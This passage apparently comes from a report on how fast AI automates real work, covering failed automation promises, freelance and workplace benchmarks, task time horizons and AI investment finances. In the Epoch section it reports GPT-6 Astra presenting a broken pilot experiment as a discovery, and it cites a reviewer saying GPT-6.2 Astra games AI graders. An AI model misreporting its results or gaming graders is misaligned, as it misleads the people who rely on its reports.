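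The consultancy Gartner expects at least one carmaker to have a fully automated assembly line before 2030, some forty years after GM's attempt. GM is still automating in small steps. In June 2026 it had more than 50 collaborative robots, designed to work beside people, attaching parts at its Factory Zero, according to Weber (2026) in *Robots Cause a Ruckus in the Motor City*. Factory Zero is GM's Hamtramck plant (Miami Herald, *GM, UAW face sudden high-stakes factory rift*).

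### Shops without cashiers

Amazon's Just Walk Out system uses cameras and shelf sensors to detect what each shopper takes, then charges them after they leave. The company opened its first cashierless Amazon Go shop to the public in Seattle in January 2018. That September, Bloomberg reported that Amazon was considering opening up to 3,000 by 2021. In January 2026, Amazon announced that it was closing all 15 of its Go shops, along with 57 Amazon Fresh grocery shops, according to Newser's *Amazon Gives Up on Its Go, Fresh Stores* (2026).

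Amazon's cashier-free checkout system needed much more human help than the company had planned. *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores* cites a report by The Information that in mid-2022 staff had to review about 700 of every 1,000 sales, 14 to 35 times the target of 20 to 50. More than 1,000 remote employees labelled video to train the system and checked cases where it had failed.

Amazon (2024) denied that the system relied on people watching remotely, and said that software generated the receipts while staff labelled shopping data to improve it. In a statement quoted in Outsource Accelerator's *Amazon’s checkout system relies on Indian workers for human review*, the company said that staff might also check "a small minority" of visits. This doesn't match the 70 percent reported for 2022, so either the rate had fallen a lot since then or the two accounts counted different things. Amazon did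 not give a figure that would settle which.

Better software would not have solved every problem with Just Walk Out. People doing a large weekly shop wanted to see a running total, so Amazon gave its big grocery shops a cart with a screen instead. Getting rid of the queue is more useful in small, busy places. Amazon says that a shop at Seattle's football stadium made 85 percent more transactions per game after installing the system. Other companies used it at more than 140 sites in April 2024, and at over 360 when Amazon closed its own shops.

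Amazon said it was closing the shops because they lacked the "economic structure to support large-scale expansion", according to Vending Connection's *Company to Close Amazon Go and Amazon Fresh Physical Stores*. Just Walk Out also competed with cheap self-checkout machines, where customers do the cashier's work and hardly any AI is needed.

### Handling objects in warehouses and homes

Moravec's paradox concerns skills like the one a warehouse worker uses to pick a sock, a bottle and a paperback out of a bin. Amazon at first avoided automating this skill by using robots that carried whole shelves to human pickers. In 2015 it held a contest for robots that could pick the items themselves. The organisers reported that the best robot picked about 30 items an hour and failed 16 percent of the time, while a person could do a harder version of the task at about 400 items an hour with very few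 errors.

Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, predicted in 2019 that robotic grasping would be a solved problem by 2029. In May 2025 Amazon said that Vulcan, a robot with a sense of touch, could handle about 75 percent of the kinds of item it stocked, at a speed comparable to its staff's. That is a big improvement in ten years, but the figure is Amazon's own, and people still have to pick the remaining kinds.

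Homes are harder to automate because each one is different. In 2010 a robot at the University of California, Berkeley, folded 50 out of 50 towels it had not encountered before, but took about 25 minutes on each. By 2025 the start-up Physical Intelligence had shown robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data. These were demonstrations, and even a robot that succeeds every time, as Berkeley's did, can be far from a useful product.

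Musk said in July 2024 that Tesla would have useful humanoid robots working in its own factories in 2025 and, he hoped, would be producing many for other companies in 2026. In January 2026 he told investors that the robots were not yet doing a material amount of work in Tesla's factories. Two other American companies reported somewhat more progress. Figure said in November 2025 that its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant in about 1,250 hours, or roughly one part every 50 seconds. The same month, Agility Robotics said its robots had moved more than 100,000 containers at a warehouse in Georgia. They had worked there commercially since mid-2024, so they averaged only about 300 containers per working day.

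In both cases the robots repeated one simple job with standard objects. Weber's article of June 2026 describes humanoids as something that many companies are "investigating and investing in", while the robots GM had just installed were collaborative robots. Humanoid robots had earned some money by 2026, but in work that involved very little of the variety that makes handling objects hard.

### Machine translation

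Léon Dostert, who led Georgetown University's translation project, predicted after the 1954 demonstration that computers might be translating important kinds of text within five years, perhaps three. The ALPAC report found in 1966 that computers still could not do this. The first success in a narrow field came in Canada, where a program began translating weather forecasts from English into French in 1977. Forecasts use few words and the same sentence patterns every day, so engineers could write adequate rules for them.

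General translation by computer came only with systems that learned from examples. Around 1990, researchers at IBM showed that a program could learn to translate by using the English and French records of Canada's parliament. Google launched its free translation service in 2006, about 47 years after Dostert's later date, and by 2016 more than 500 million people were using it. That year Google replaced the original method with neural networks, which its researchers said had cut translation errors by an average of 60 percent on several language pairs.

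Machine translation came into wide use while it was still unreliable. Travellers can tolerate clumsy sentences, but courts that need accurate translations still hire human translators.

### Where learning methods ended the wait

| Case | Promise | Outcome | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology | AI better than radiologists by 2021, or perhaps 2026 | Radiologists still in charge, and more in demand | Technical and legal |
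| GM factories | 14,000 robots by 1990 and a plant running with the lights off | Lights-out plant closed in 1992 | Technical and organisational, later economic |
| Tesla Model 3 | 5,000 cars a week by the end of 2017 | Reached six months late, with more manual work | Technical |
| Cashierless shops | Up to 3,000 Amazon Go shops by 2021 (under consideration) | None of Amazon's own, but over 360 licensed sites | Technical at first, then economic |
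| Handling objects | Grasping solved by 2029 | About 75 percent of Amazon's items in 2025 | Technical |
| Translation | Important kinds of text by 1959 | Mass use from 2006, 47 years late | Technical |

Translation is the only case in the table where a general learning method clearly ended the delay. Nobody could write down all the rules of a language, but people had already produced millions of translated sentences for a program to learn from. Learning methods have also made robots much better at handling objects, but progress has been slower because developers had no comparable record of how people use their hands.

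Hinton made his prediction about radiology because deep learning had become so good at recognising images, and Amazon built Just Walk Out, its system for cashierless shops, around the same advance. In both fields, much of the trouble came from the parts of the job after recognition. In car assembly, machine learning has helped mainly with inspection, and the most successful robots, the welders, did not need to learn.

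A better learning method may solve the technical problems of automating a job sooner without removing the legal and commercial obstacles. The technical problems matter most for when human-level AI arrives. Software can learn to read scans even if the law keeps radiologists in charge, and a carmaker with spare capacity would not buy even a perfect robot. Such obstacles delay human-level AI mainly by reducing sales.

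### Tasks that fell sooner than expected

These cases do not show how long delays typically are, because they are well known largely for their broken promises. Suppose forecasters predict when 100 tasks will be automated, and half are automated ten years early and half ten years late. The forecasts are right on average, but a writer who collects only the failures will report a typical delay of ten years. Dostert was also seeking support for his project when he guessed five years, so the 47 years reflect his optimism as well as the difficulty of translation.

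AI has learned to do some tasks much sooner than informed people expected. Paul Christiano, who lost his bets on self-driving cars because he was too optimistic, put the chance of an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at about 8 percent. A Google DeepMind system reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Progress in coding has been similarly fast.

To get a fair sample, a researcher would start with a list of tasks and predicted dates recorded before the results were known, and follow up all of them or a random selection. Judges would need a fixed standard for each task, such as matching a professional's speed and error rate, and preferably would not know the predicted dates. The researcher would also have to include tasks that nobody has automated yet, because leaving them out would make the typical delay look too short. A task predicted for 2020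 that is still not automated in 2026, for example, is at least six years late.

Richard Albright's *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002) assessed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had described in 1967 as very likely by the end of the century. Fewer than half of the forecasts were both right and on time, but about 80 percent of those in computing and communications were. Because the study followed up a complete list, it is better evidence than any collection of failures. But the list covered technology in general, and because it contained only innovations that Kahn and Wiener thought very likely, it could not include developments they did not expect.

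*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace et al., 2018) reports a 2016 survey that asked AI researchers when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks. The typical answer for writing a good high-school essay was 2026, and language models could do that by about 2023. For folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant, the typical answer was about 2022, but no robot could do it then. The survey's list is more relevant than a collection of failed predictions, which would have included the laundry and left out the essay. These two tasks don't show how accurate the other 30 predictions were. Even results for all 32 would apply mainly to tasks that are easy to define, and would reveal little about jobs like running a hospital ward or a building site, which were not on the list.

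## How well current AI systems do real work

Researchers can judge how hard work is to automate by looking at old predictions, or by giving today's AI systems work that somebody has paid for and checking whether the results are good enough to use. Since 2025, several groups have built tests that resemble paid work more closely than examinations do. AI systems that do well in professional examinations still fail most of the hardest of these tests.

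### Freelance projects with human judges

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 240 projects that professionals have completed, most of them freelance jobs. To build it, researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, recruited 358 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work. Each project has a brief, the files needed to do the job, and what the professional delivered. The work includes product design, architecture, animation, music, data analysis and web applications. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some long ones raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

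An AI agent receives the brief and the files and works alone. Trained judges then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they rate the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. The judges agree more than 94 percent of the time. The researchers first tried scoring each project against a checklist, but a design could satisfy the checklist and still fall below professional standards.

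In October 2025 the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5 percent, or six of 240 projects. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached about 16 percent. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1 percent, based on the 218 projects that the judges could score before the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed all the others, its rate would have been 14.6 percent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8 percent, which matches 38 of 240 projects, so the Center may have scored the rest later. The margin of error on such a score is about five points either way, which makes the ranking of models with similar scores uncertain, but the rise from six projects to 38 is much too large to be luck.

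Better models account for only part of the rise. Scaffolds, the software through which models open files and use tools, improved too. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, report that the first agents had one hour per project and little useful software installed. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the money ran out. More time and software were not enough by themselves, since Claude Opus 4.5 had both and scored only about 4 percent. In a fairer comparison between models, using similar setups in July, Fable 5 scored nearly twice Claude Opus 4.8's 8.3 percent, although the Center allowed Fable 5 $150 per project instead of $50 because it costs more to run.

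At these success rates, the AI is not obviously cheaper than a freelancer. If every attempt used the full $150 limit, Fable 5 would cost about $950 per acceptable project (150/0.158), well above the average human price. Most attempts cost less than that, and a client could save money by giving the agent only the kinds of project it does well. But the client would still have to check which attempts succeeded.

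The Center tried having another AI agent judge the work. It adjusted the agent's standard until the agent accepted about 3 percent of earlier models' work, as people had, and then had it judge two newer models. The agent ranked the models correctly but accepted 18.8 percent of Opus 4.8's projects, while people accepted 8.3 percent. So at least 56 percent of the projects it accepted were not good enough by human judges' standard. In one project, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and had no textures. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in design software and inspect it, and current agents are weak at operating such software.

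The Remote Labor Index covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Its designers left out physical work, projects that require talking to people, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also left out back-end programming, which their judges could not easily assess. AI is good at programming, so not all the omissions make it look better than it is. Epoch AI's benchmark review, *Remote Labor Index*, does not rate the index's quality because there was too little information.

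The score that would count as human level is also unclear. Suppose a second, equally skilled freelancer redid every project, and the judges called a fifth of the pairs ties. The second freelancer would win half of the remaining pairs, so the judges would rate the new work at least as good in only 60 percent of cases. An AI system could therefore match professionals on these projects with a score well below 100 percent. Fable 5's score of 16 percent is probably still far below human level.

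### Epoch AI's test of its own jobs

Epoch AI has tried to automate the work of its own staff. Its *How close is AI to taking my job* describes the method, which is to choose tasks that people do regularly, test AI on them, and repeat the test as AI improves. Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried this on his own job in February. The AI failed every task, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade.

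In October 2026 Epoch ran a larger test, with six models and 11 tasks. The tasks included designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools, researching AI data centres and planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

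*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements of Epoch's tasks on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had handed it in. The models did best at coding and data analysis, where the task was clear. They did worse when they had to use judgement or learn a style from examples. For instance, Fable 5.1 produced a chart too crowded to read easily, even though it had seen many of Epoch's charts.

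GPT-6 Astra made a more serious mistake when it had to run a small pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their output length limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do, and someone who read only the report could easily have believed it.

Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch removed that task from the test as too easy and now partly automates it in its daily work. Removing tasks once AI can do them makes progress look slower than it is, but the effect is small so far. Including the chart as a twelfth task with a perfect score would have raised the average from 65 to about 68 percent.

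On 17 November Epoch published results for newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on real Epoch tasks, and none met the standard for an employee. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, so leading on benchmarks was not enough to meet that standard. Epoch is a small research organisation with its own high standards, and a business that needed plainer charts and routine reports might have accepted more of the models' work. But Epoch's staff know what they need from the work, which outside judges have to guess.

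### Why a benchmark task is easier than a job

Brand and Burnham compared the Remote Labor Index with two other tests of valuable work. OpenAI created GDPval, and the company Mercor created APEX-Agents. In February 2026 the best scores on the three were far apart:

| Benchmark | Work covered | Average time for a person | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 240 projects, mostly with visual results | 29 hours | 4 percent |
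| APEX-Agents | 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law | 2 hours | 30 percent |
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | 7 hours | 74 percent |

GDPval's 74 percent, in the last row, means that experts preferred the AI's work to a professional's, or called it a tie, about three times in four. This does not show that AI can already do most office work, because in a GDPval task the AI gets all the instructions it needs and any reference files, and has to produce one finished product. Office employees often have to find out what the manager wants, locate the right version of a file, and ask again when two instructions conflict.

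APEX-Agents is more realistic in one respect, because its designers added irrelevant files and half-finished projects. But like the other two, it tests the AI in a single exchange. None of the three requires the AI to follow a company's general policies, adjust its approach after a client's comments, or deal with the consequences of a decision it made a month earlier. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that even near-perfect scores would change jobs without replacing them. Workers would spend less time producing documents and more time planning, delegating and checking, as many programmers already do.

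That expectation is reasonable for AI systems that score well and improve no further. It is less certain for future systems that score close to 100 percent, because they may also be better at the parts of the job the benchmarks leave out. For example, language models can practise talking with clients, and nothing in the three tests shows that this will be especially hard to learn.

Newer scores are higher but mostly come from the developers. The Hindustan Times article *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports scores of 53.9 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 51.4 percent for Fable 5.2 on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. Fable 5.2 also scored 64.9 percent on a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6 percent for Fable 5.1. That is a large improvement in a kind of work the office benchmarks do not test, though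 a simulator leaves out much of what makes real objects hard to handle.

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, an essay in One Useful Thing, the business professor Ethan Mollick describes the AI model Fable 5.2 as "almost" artificial general intelligence. He defines this as a system as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, which is a lower bar than human-level AI. His definition excludes physical work, dealing with other people, and most actual jobs, since using a computer is only one part of them. Fable 5.2 wrote six working games for a small keypad at the first attempt. When asked to start a business, it compared 22 ideas and read public agendas from 201 local governments to prepare its first product, a newsletter for equipment sales staff. Mollick thinks the remaining gaps are no longer simple errors or invented facts, which makes them harder to describe, and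 they may also be harder to measure.

### Longer tasks and dependable ones

METR's time horizons rose much faster in 2025 than AI's reliability did. On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50 percent chance of completing tasks that take people 289 minutes, but an 80 percent chance only for tasks that take 27 minutes. The second time horizon is 9 percent of the first, whereas Ord's model predicts 32 percent.

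Nine months earlier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes. Between the two models, the 50 percent horizon grew almost fivefold, while the 80 percent horizon less than doubled. The wider gap also means a longer wait for reliability: if horizons double every four months, the 80 percent horizon is about 14 months behind the 50 percent horizon, instead of the seven months that Ord's model implies.

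Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the original tests included few tasks that took people many hours. The mix of easy and hard tasks that Zhao warned about could also lower the ratio, so a low ratio does not show that Opus 4.5 failed at random.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put Opus 4.5's 50 percent horizon at 320 minutes on a larger set of tasks. In March METR corrected a modelling problem that had raised recent models' values by up to a fifth. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR gave a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, but warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. They can't distinguish a model that works dependably for a week from one that only just passed that limit. Mythos's 80 percent horizon would be about an hour and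 a half if its ratio to the 50 percent horizon were still 0.09, or about five hours if the ratio were 0.32.

Time horizons may also be the wrong measure outside programming. On the Remote Labor Index, AI's success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took people longer. Current models can finish some digital art or code in minutes that would take a person hours, but they cannot transcribe music or try out a video game as it runs, which a professional can do quickly. So forecasters cannot assume from a 16-hour horizon in software that AI can do two days of any office job.

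Repeated attempts test reliability more directly. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's results from a benchmark in which a model answers questions from real spreadsheets and reports. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 percent of the questions correctly on all five attempts. Most published benchmarks give only a model's average score on a single attempt, which for Astra could be anywhere from 62.5 percent, if it never answered the other questions correctly, to 92.5 percent, if it missed each of them only once. Either way, an employer couldn't count on a correct answer every time for more than a third of the questions.

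### More code, but fewer finished products

AI has advanced furthest in software, so the gap between doing tasks and producing something useful should show there first. Anthropic says one of its engineers had Fable 5.2 build a prototype operating system from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 other agents for eight days, and the resulting system starts on a laptop and has windows, file storage and an installer. This is a single example chosen by the developer, but a year earlier the longest time horizons METR had measured were only a few hours.

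The effect on ordinary software has been smaller. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads.

Weak links could explain the gap between coding activity and releases. If coding had taken up about 36 percent of the time, making it 2.8 times as fast and leaving every other step unchanged would raise releases by 30 percent. The rest of the time would have gone to deciding what to build, testing it and fixing what users complain about. But the 180 percent rise in activity may overstate how much AI helps developers, because they may be writing more code than a product needs, or code they later throw away. The lack of a matching rise in downloads is weaker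 evidence about AI, because people want only so many new programs, however good they are.

Research has a similar gap. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research? Early evidence from two case studies* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both of the resulting papers. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had much the same result. The study covers only two cases, and the researchers judging the papers had already answered the same questions in their own way, which may have made them hard to please.

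Still, the result fits GPT-6 Astra's failed pilot experiment at Epoch. In both tests, the agents could do the technical work but could not turn it into research that experts would accept. This weakens the hope that automated researchers will soon solve the other hard tasks, because people would still have to choose the experiments and interpret the results.

### Are the failures going away?

AI systems are clearly failing less often on fixed sets of tasks. Fable 5 succeeded at 32 more projects on the Remote Labor Index than the best agent had about eight months earlier, and Epoch, which once used basic charts to test AI, now partly automates making them. Nobody has identified a kind of computer work at which AI hasn't improved over several generations of models.

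The remaining failures look more like poor judgement than missing skills, such as a misleading picture, a crowded chart, or a broken experiment presented as a discovery. Some may be getting more common. In a review titled *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator thezvi finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misunderstands what the user wants, a fault he thought developers had fixed. He adds that it is good at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly. This is one reviewer's impression, but it suggests a cause. Developers can most easily train a model on work that a program can score, and a program cannot easily score whether the model understood the request.

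An average score can obscure whether a model's failures are disappearing or some will persist. Suppose a task has ten requirements, and work is acceptable only if it meets all of them. A model that meets each requirement independently 65 percent of the time will produce acceptable work in about 1 percent of attempts. At 90 percent per requirement, it will succeed in 35 percent of attempts, and at 99 percent, in 90 percent. Acceptable work would then be rare for a long time and suddenly become common. But a model that always meets nine requirements and never meets the tenth also scores 90 percent, and none of its work is acceptable. Epoch's published average of 65 percent is compatible with either pattern.

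The evidence so far suggests that AI systems are failing less, but that their judgement is improving more slowly than their technical skill. It covers barely a year, which is too short to show that poor judgement will remain an obstacle for a decade.

Results in 2027 should be more informative. In the eight months leading up to Fable 5's result, the odds of success on the Remote Labor Index rose about sevenfold, from 6 successes and 234 failures to 38 successes and 202 failures. Part of that rise came from better scaffolds, which developers can improve only so much. If the odds keep growing at the same pace, the best automation rate will be about 79 percent a year after Fable 5's result. If the rate keeps gaining the same number of percentage points each month, it will be about 36 percent. A score below 25 percent would mean that progress had slowed.

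Which projects future models fail will also matter. If three or four new generations all fail the same hundred of the 202 projects that Fable 5 failed, there is probably a group of projects that stay hard as models improve, even if the average keeps rising. There is no such group if models gradually complete the 202, a few at a time, across all kinds of work. To distinguish these cases, the Center would have to publish results for each project, keep its human judges, and run every project several times with the same scaffold and budget.

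For Epoch's tasks, the most useful sign would be a model that designs an experiment, detects when the setup has failed, and writes a report that a senior researcher accepts without changes. It would have to succeed on nearly every attempt and on new questions, since developers may train their models on the published ones. If models still could not do this by the end of 2027, despite much higher coding scores, a delay of several years in reaching human-level AI would become more likely.

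## Whether AI investment is paying for itself

AI systems still fail most of the hardest tests of paid work, yet their developers sell tens of billions of dollars' worth of AI services a year. Investors have so far kept funding AI without steady economic value because of what they expect it to earn later, but a common view is that funding will last only if that value arrives. Spending has now outgrown the income of some of the world's richest companies, so they need money from lenders and new shareholders, who may be less patient.

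### What the largest buyers spend

The hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, and they pay for most of the world's new AI data centres. The Tribune (2026) reports an estimate by the investment bank Jefferies that these four had capital expenditure of $202 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 108 percent more than a year earlier. The consensus forecast for 2027 is $1.04 trillion. Four quarters at the third-quarter rate would total $808 billion, so reaching the forecast would require a further rise of nearly 30 percent.

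Some of these companies already spend more than they take in. Free cash flow is the cash a company has left after running costs and capital expenditure. Alphabet's free cash flow was negative in the second quarter of 2026, for the first time in its 22 years as a public company, according to CNA's *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026). In the third quarter it was minus $9.1 billion, although Alphabet reported a profit of $26.2 billion. This is possible because accountants spread the cost of a chip over the years it is in use, while Alphabet pays for it upfront.

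Alphabet's capital expenditure for the quarter was $51.4 billion, or 121 percent of the cash its operations brought in, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. The company sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of stock in the same quarter. Its 2026 plan required another $63–73 billion of spending by the end of December. If its operations brought in about $42 billion again, that cash would fall $21–31 billion short of the planned spending.

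Meta's free cash flow was also negative, while Microsoft's was positive. NDTV Profit cites a Jefferies figure of minus $35 billion for Amazon, but Amazon usually reports free cash flow over twelve months, so the number may not be comparable with Alphabet's.

The companies can still raise very large sums. In one week in late October, SpaceX closed $40 billion of debt financing, Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds and Meta announced plans to raise $95 billion by selling shares, according to *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026). But lenders are charging more. Since October, the gap between yields on Amazon, Alphabet and Meta bonds and yields on government bonds has widened, and the price of insurance against a default by Oracle or CoreWeave has jumped.

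CoreWeave is a "neocloud", a smaller company that rents out AI chips and has few other sources of income. It had about $47 billion of debt at the end of September, according to *Hyperscaler-Aktien im Nachthandel* (2026), an article on a German investors' site. Jefferies reports that the yield on CoreWeave's borrowing has risen from 7.62 to 8.36 percent. If CoreWeave had to refinance all its debt at a rate 0.74 percentage points higher, it would pay about $350 million more in interest a year.

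Part of the increase reflects a general rise in interest rates and has little to do with doubts about AI. Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026) reports that the US Federal Reserve raised rates in 2026 for the first time since 2023, and that yields on long-term government bonds reached levels last seen in 2002.

The growth of the cloud businesses is the best evidence that the spending is paying off. In the third quarter, Google Cloud's revenue rose 103 percent from a year earlier, to $30.7 billion, and Amazon's cloud revenue rose 39 percent, to $46 billion. Asianet Newsable reports that Microsoft's Azure grew 48 percent, up from 43 percent the quarter before. Google Cloud's customers have signed contracts for another $561 billion. But some of the largest customers are AI laboratories, which pay partly with money from investors.

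### What the laboratories earn

Anthropic had to publish its accounts to sell shares to the public in November. It had a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but about $72.4 billion of that was an accounting adjustment, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing* (2026). Anthropic had issued debt that holders could convert into shares, and the value of that debt rose along with the company's. The operating loss, which excludes such adjustments, was $693 million.

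OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from press reports of what it told investors and are less certain. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) covers OpenAI's third-quarter results. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, gives OpenAI's commitments and reserves. The Anthropic figures below come from its amended filing, as summarised in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

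| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth from the second quarter | 47 percent | about 50 percent |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $0.57 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Funds at the end of September | $131.8 billion | more than $130 billion |
| Commitments, mostly for computing | $895.4 billion | about $750 billion |

Anthropic comes close to covering its current costs, including the development of new models, and it made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. OpenAI spends about two dollars for each dollar it earns. Together, the two companies' revenue covered about 70 percent of their operating costs. This puts them in a much stronger position than the AI laboratories of the 1970s.

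Revenue growth may already be slowing. OpenAI's annualised revenue, an estimate of a year's sales at the current rate, was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below the company's internal target. People familiar with the matter blamed the weak reception of its GPT-6.2 model. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI surprised investors with an annualised figure $20 billion lower than the one it had given them a month before. Annualised revenue depends on what a company chooses to project forward, so booked revenue is a better guide.

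OpenAI's $130 billion in reserves would cover about three years of operating losses at their current level, if it could spend all of that money. But the losses will probably grow, because OpenAI has promised to buy about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Spread evenly over four years, that is almost $190 billion a year, nearly four times its annualised revenue. OpenAI therefore has to grow very fast, raise much more money or renegotiate its contracts.

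### A trillion dollars over five years

Suppose companies spend $1 trillion on chips and buildings in one year and write off the cost evenly over five. They need $200 billion a year from customers to recover the money, before they pay for electricity, staff or research. Interest at 5 percent on the whole sum would add $50 billion in the first year.

Five years is a rough average for assets with very different lifetimes. If $600 billion was spent on chips that lasted five years and $400 billion on buildings that lasted twenty, the annual cost would be $140 billion. If the chips lasted only three years, it would be $220 billion.

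A sound count of the revenue available to pay for AI investment includes what final customers pay but leaves out what AI laboratories pay to cloud companies, because counting both overstates the total. Microsoft received about $10 billion from OpenAI in the third quarter, according to *Hyperscaler-Aktien im Nachthandel*, and OpenAI received about $10 billion from its own customers. Adding the two gives $20 billion, but only about half of that came from people and businesses outside the AI industry.

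OpenAI and Anthropic together had $27 billion in revenue in the third quarter, or $108 billion at a yearly rate. The two companies count sales through cloud partners differently. Anthropic includes everything customers pay for its models, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales (*OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал*, 2026). OpenAI's customers therefore paid somewhat more than its revenue.

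Cloud companies also sell AI computing to other businesses, but they do not report those sales separately. A generous estimate would treat all of the past year's growth at Google Cloud and Amazon's cloud business as AI sales to customers other than the laboratories. Their combined quarterly revenue grew by about $28.5 billion, or $114 billion at a yearly rate, which would raise the total to $222 billion. This overstates those sales, because some of the growth came from the laboratories and some had nothing to do with AI. But the estimate also leaves out Azure's other AI customers and any extra advertising revenue that AI brings to Google and Meta. Current AI revenue is therefore probably between half and slightly more than all of the required $200 billion.

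The laboratories cannot spend all of that revenue on equipment, because they have other costs. Anthropic spent about 55 percent of its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. If the laboratories alone had to cover the $200 billion, and spent the same share of their revenue on computing, they would need sales of about $360 billion a year, 3.4 times their third-quarter rate. They would reach that level in about nine months at the latest quarterly growth rate of 48 percent, or in three years at 50 percent a year.

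A second year of spending at the same level would add another $200 billion to annual write-offs, and after five years the companies would have to write off $1 trillion every year. To support a boom on this scale, revenue therefore has to keep growing for several years, beyond the level that covers today's costs. If growth stopped, companies would have good reason to cut spending even though their existing AI services were profitable.

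### Being right about AI and still going bankrupt

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained in February 2026 why he would not buy as much computing power as his own forecasts seemed to justify. He believed that AI systems could amount to a "country of geniuses" in a data centre within one to two years, but he was much less sure when trillions of dollars in revenue would follow. He said the revenue could take another year or two, or even five, though he doubted it would take that long. Ma (2026) quotes the main steps of his argument in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*.

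A company has to order a data centre one to two years before it can use it. At the start of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at roughly $10 billion a year, after growing about tenfold annually. Two more years of such growth would bring it to $1 trillion, so the company could in theory commit to buying $1 trillion of computing a year. The calculations in the table show what would happen if it did so and revenue grew more slowly than that.

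| Growth after the start of 2026 | Yearly revenue two years later | Shortfall against a $1 trillion bill |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold each year | $1,000 billion | none |
| Slightly below tenfold | $800 billion | $200 billion |
| Fivefold each year | $250 billion | $750 billion |
| Tenfold, but a year late | $100 billion | $900 billion |

Amodei said that even with $800 billion of revenue, nothing could save a company that had bought so much. In every row of the table, customers want the technology and sales grow faster than almost any company's ever have. The buyer fails because it has committed to payments in advance without being able to guarantee the income to cover them. Buying too little is a much smaller risk, because the company loses some sales to competitors. Waiting for later revenue would not save a company that bought too much, because after five years most of its chips would need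 replacing.

Anthropic's results since then support both his optimism and his caution. Its revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. It will beat tenfold growth for the year if it brings in at least $12.6 billion in the last quarter, less than it did in the third. But its quarterly growth fell from 144 to 47 percent. Four quarters at 47 percent would multiply revenue by about 4.7, slightly less than the fivefold growth he said would bankrupt a company that had counted on tenfold growth.

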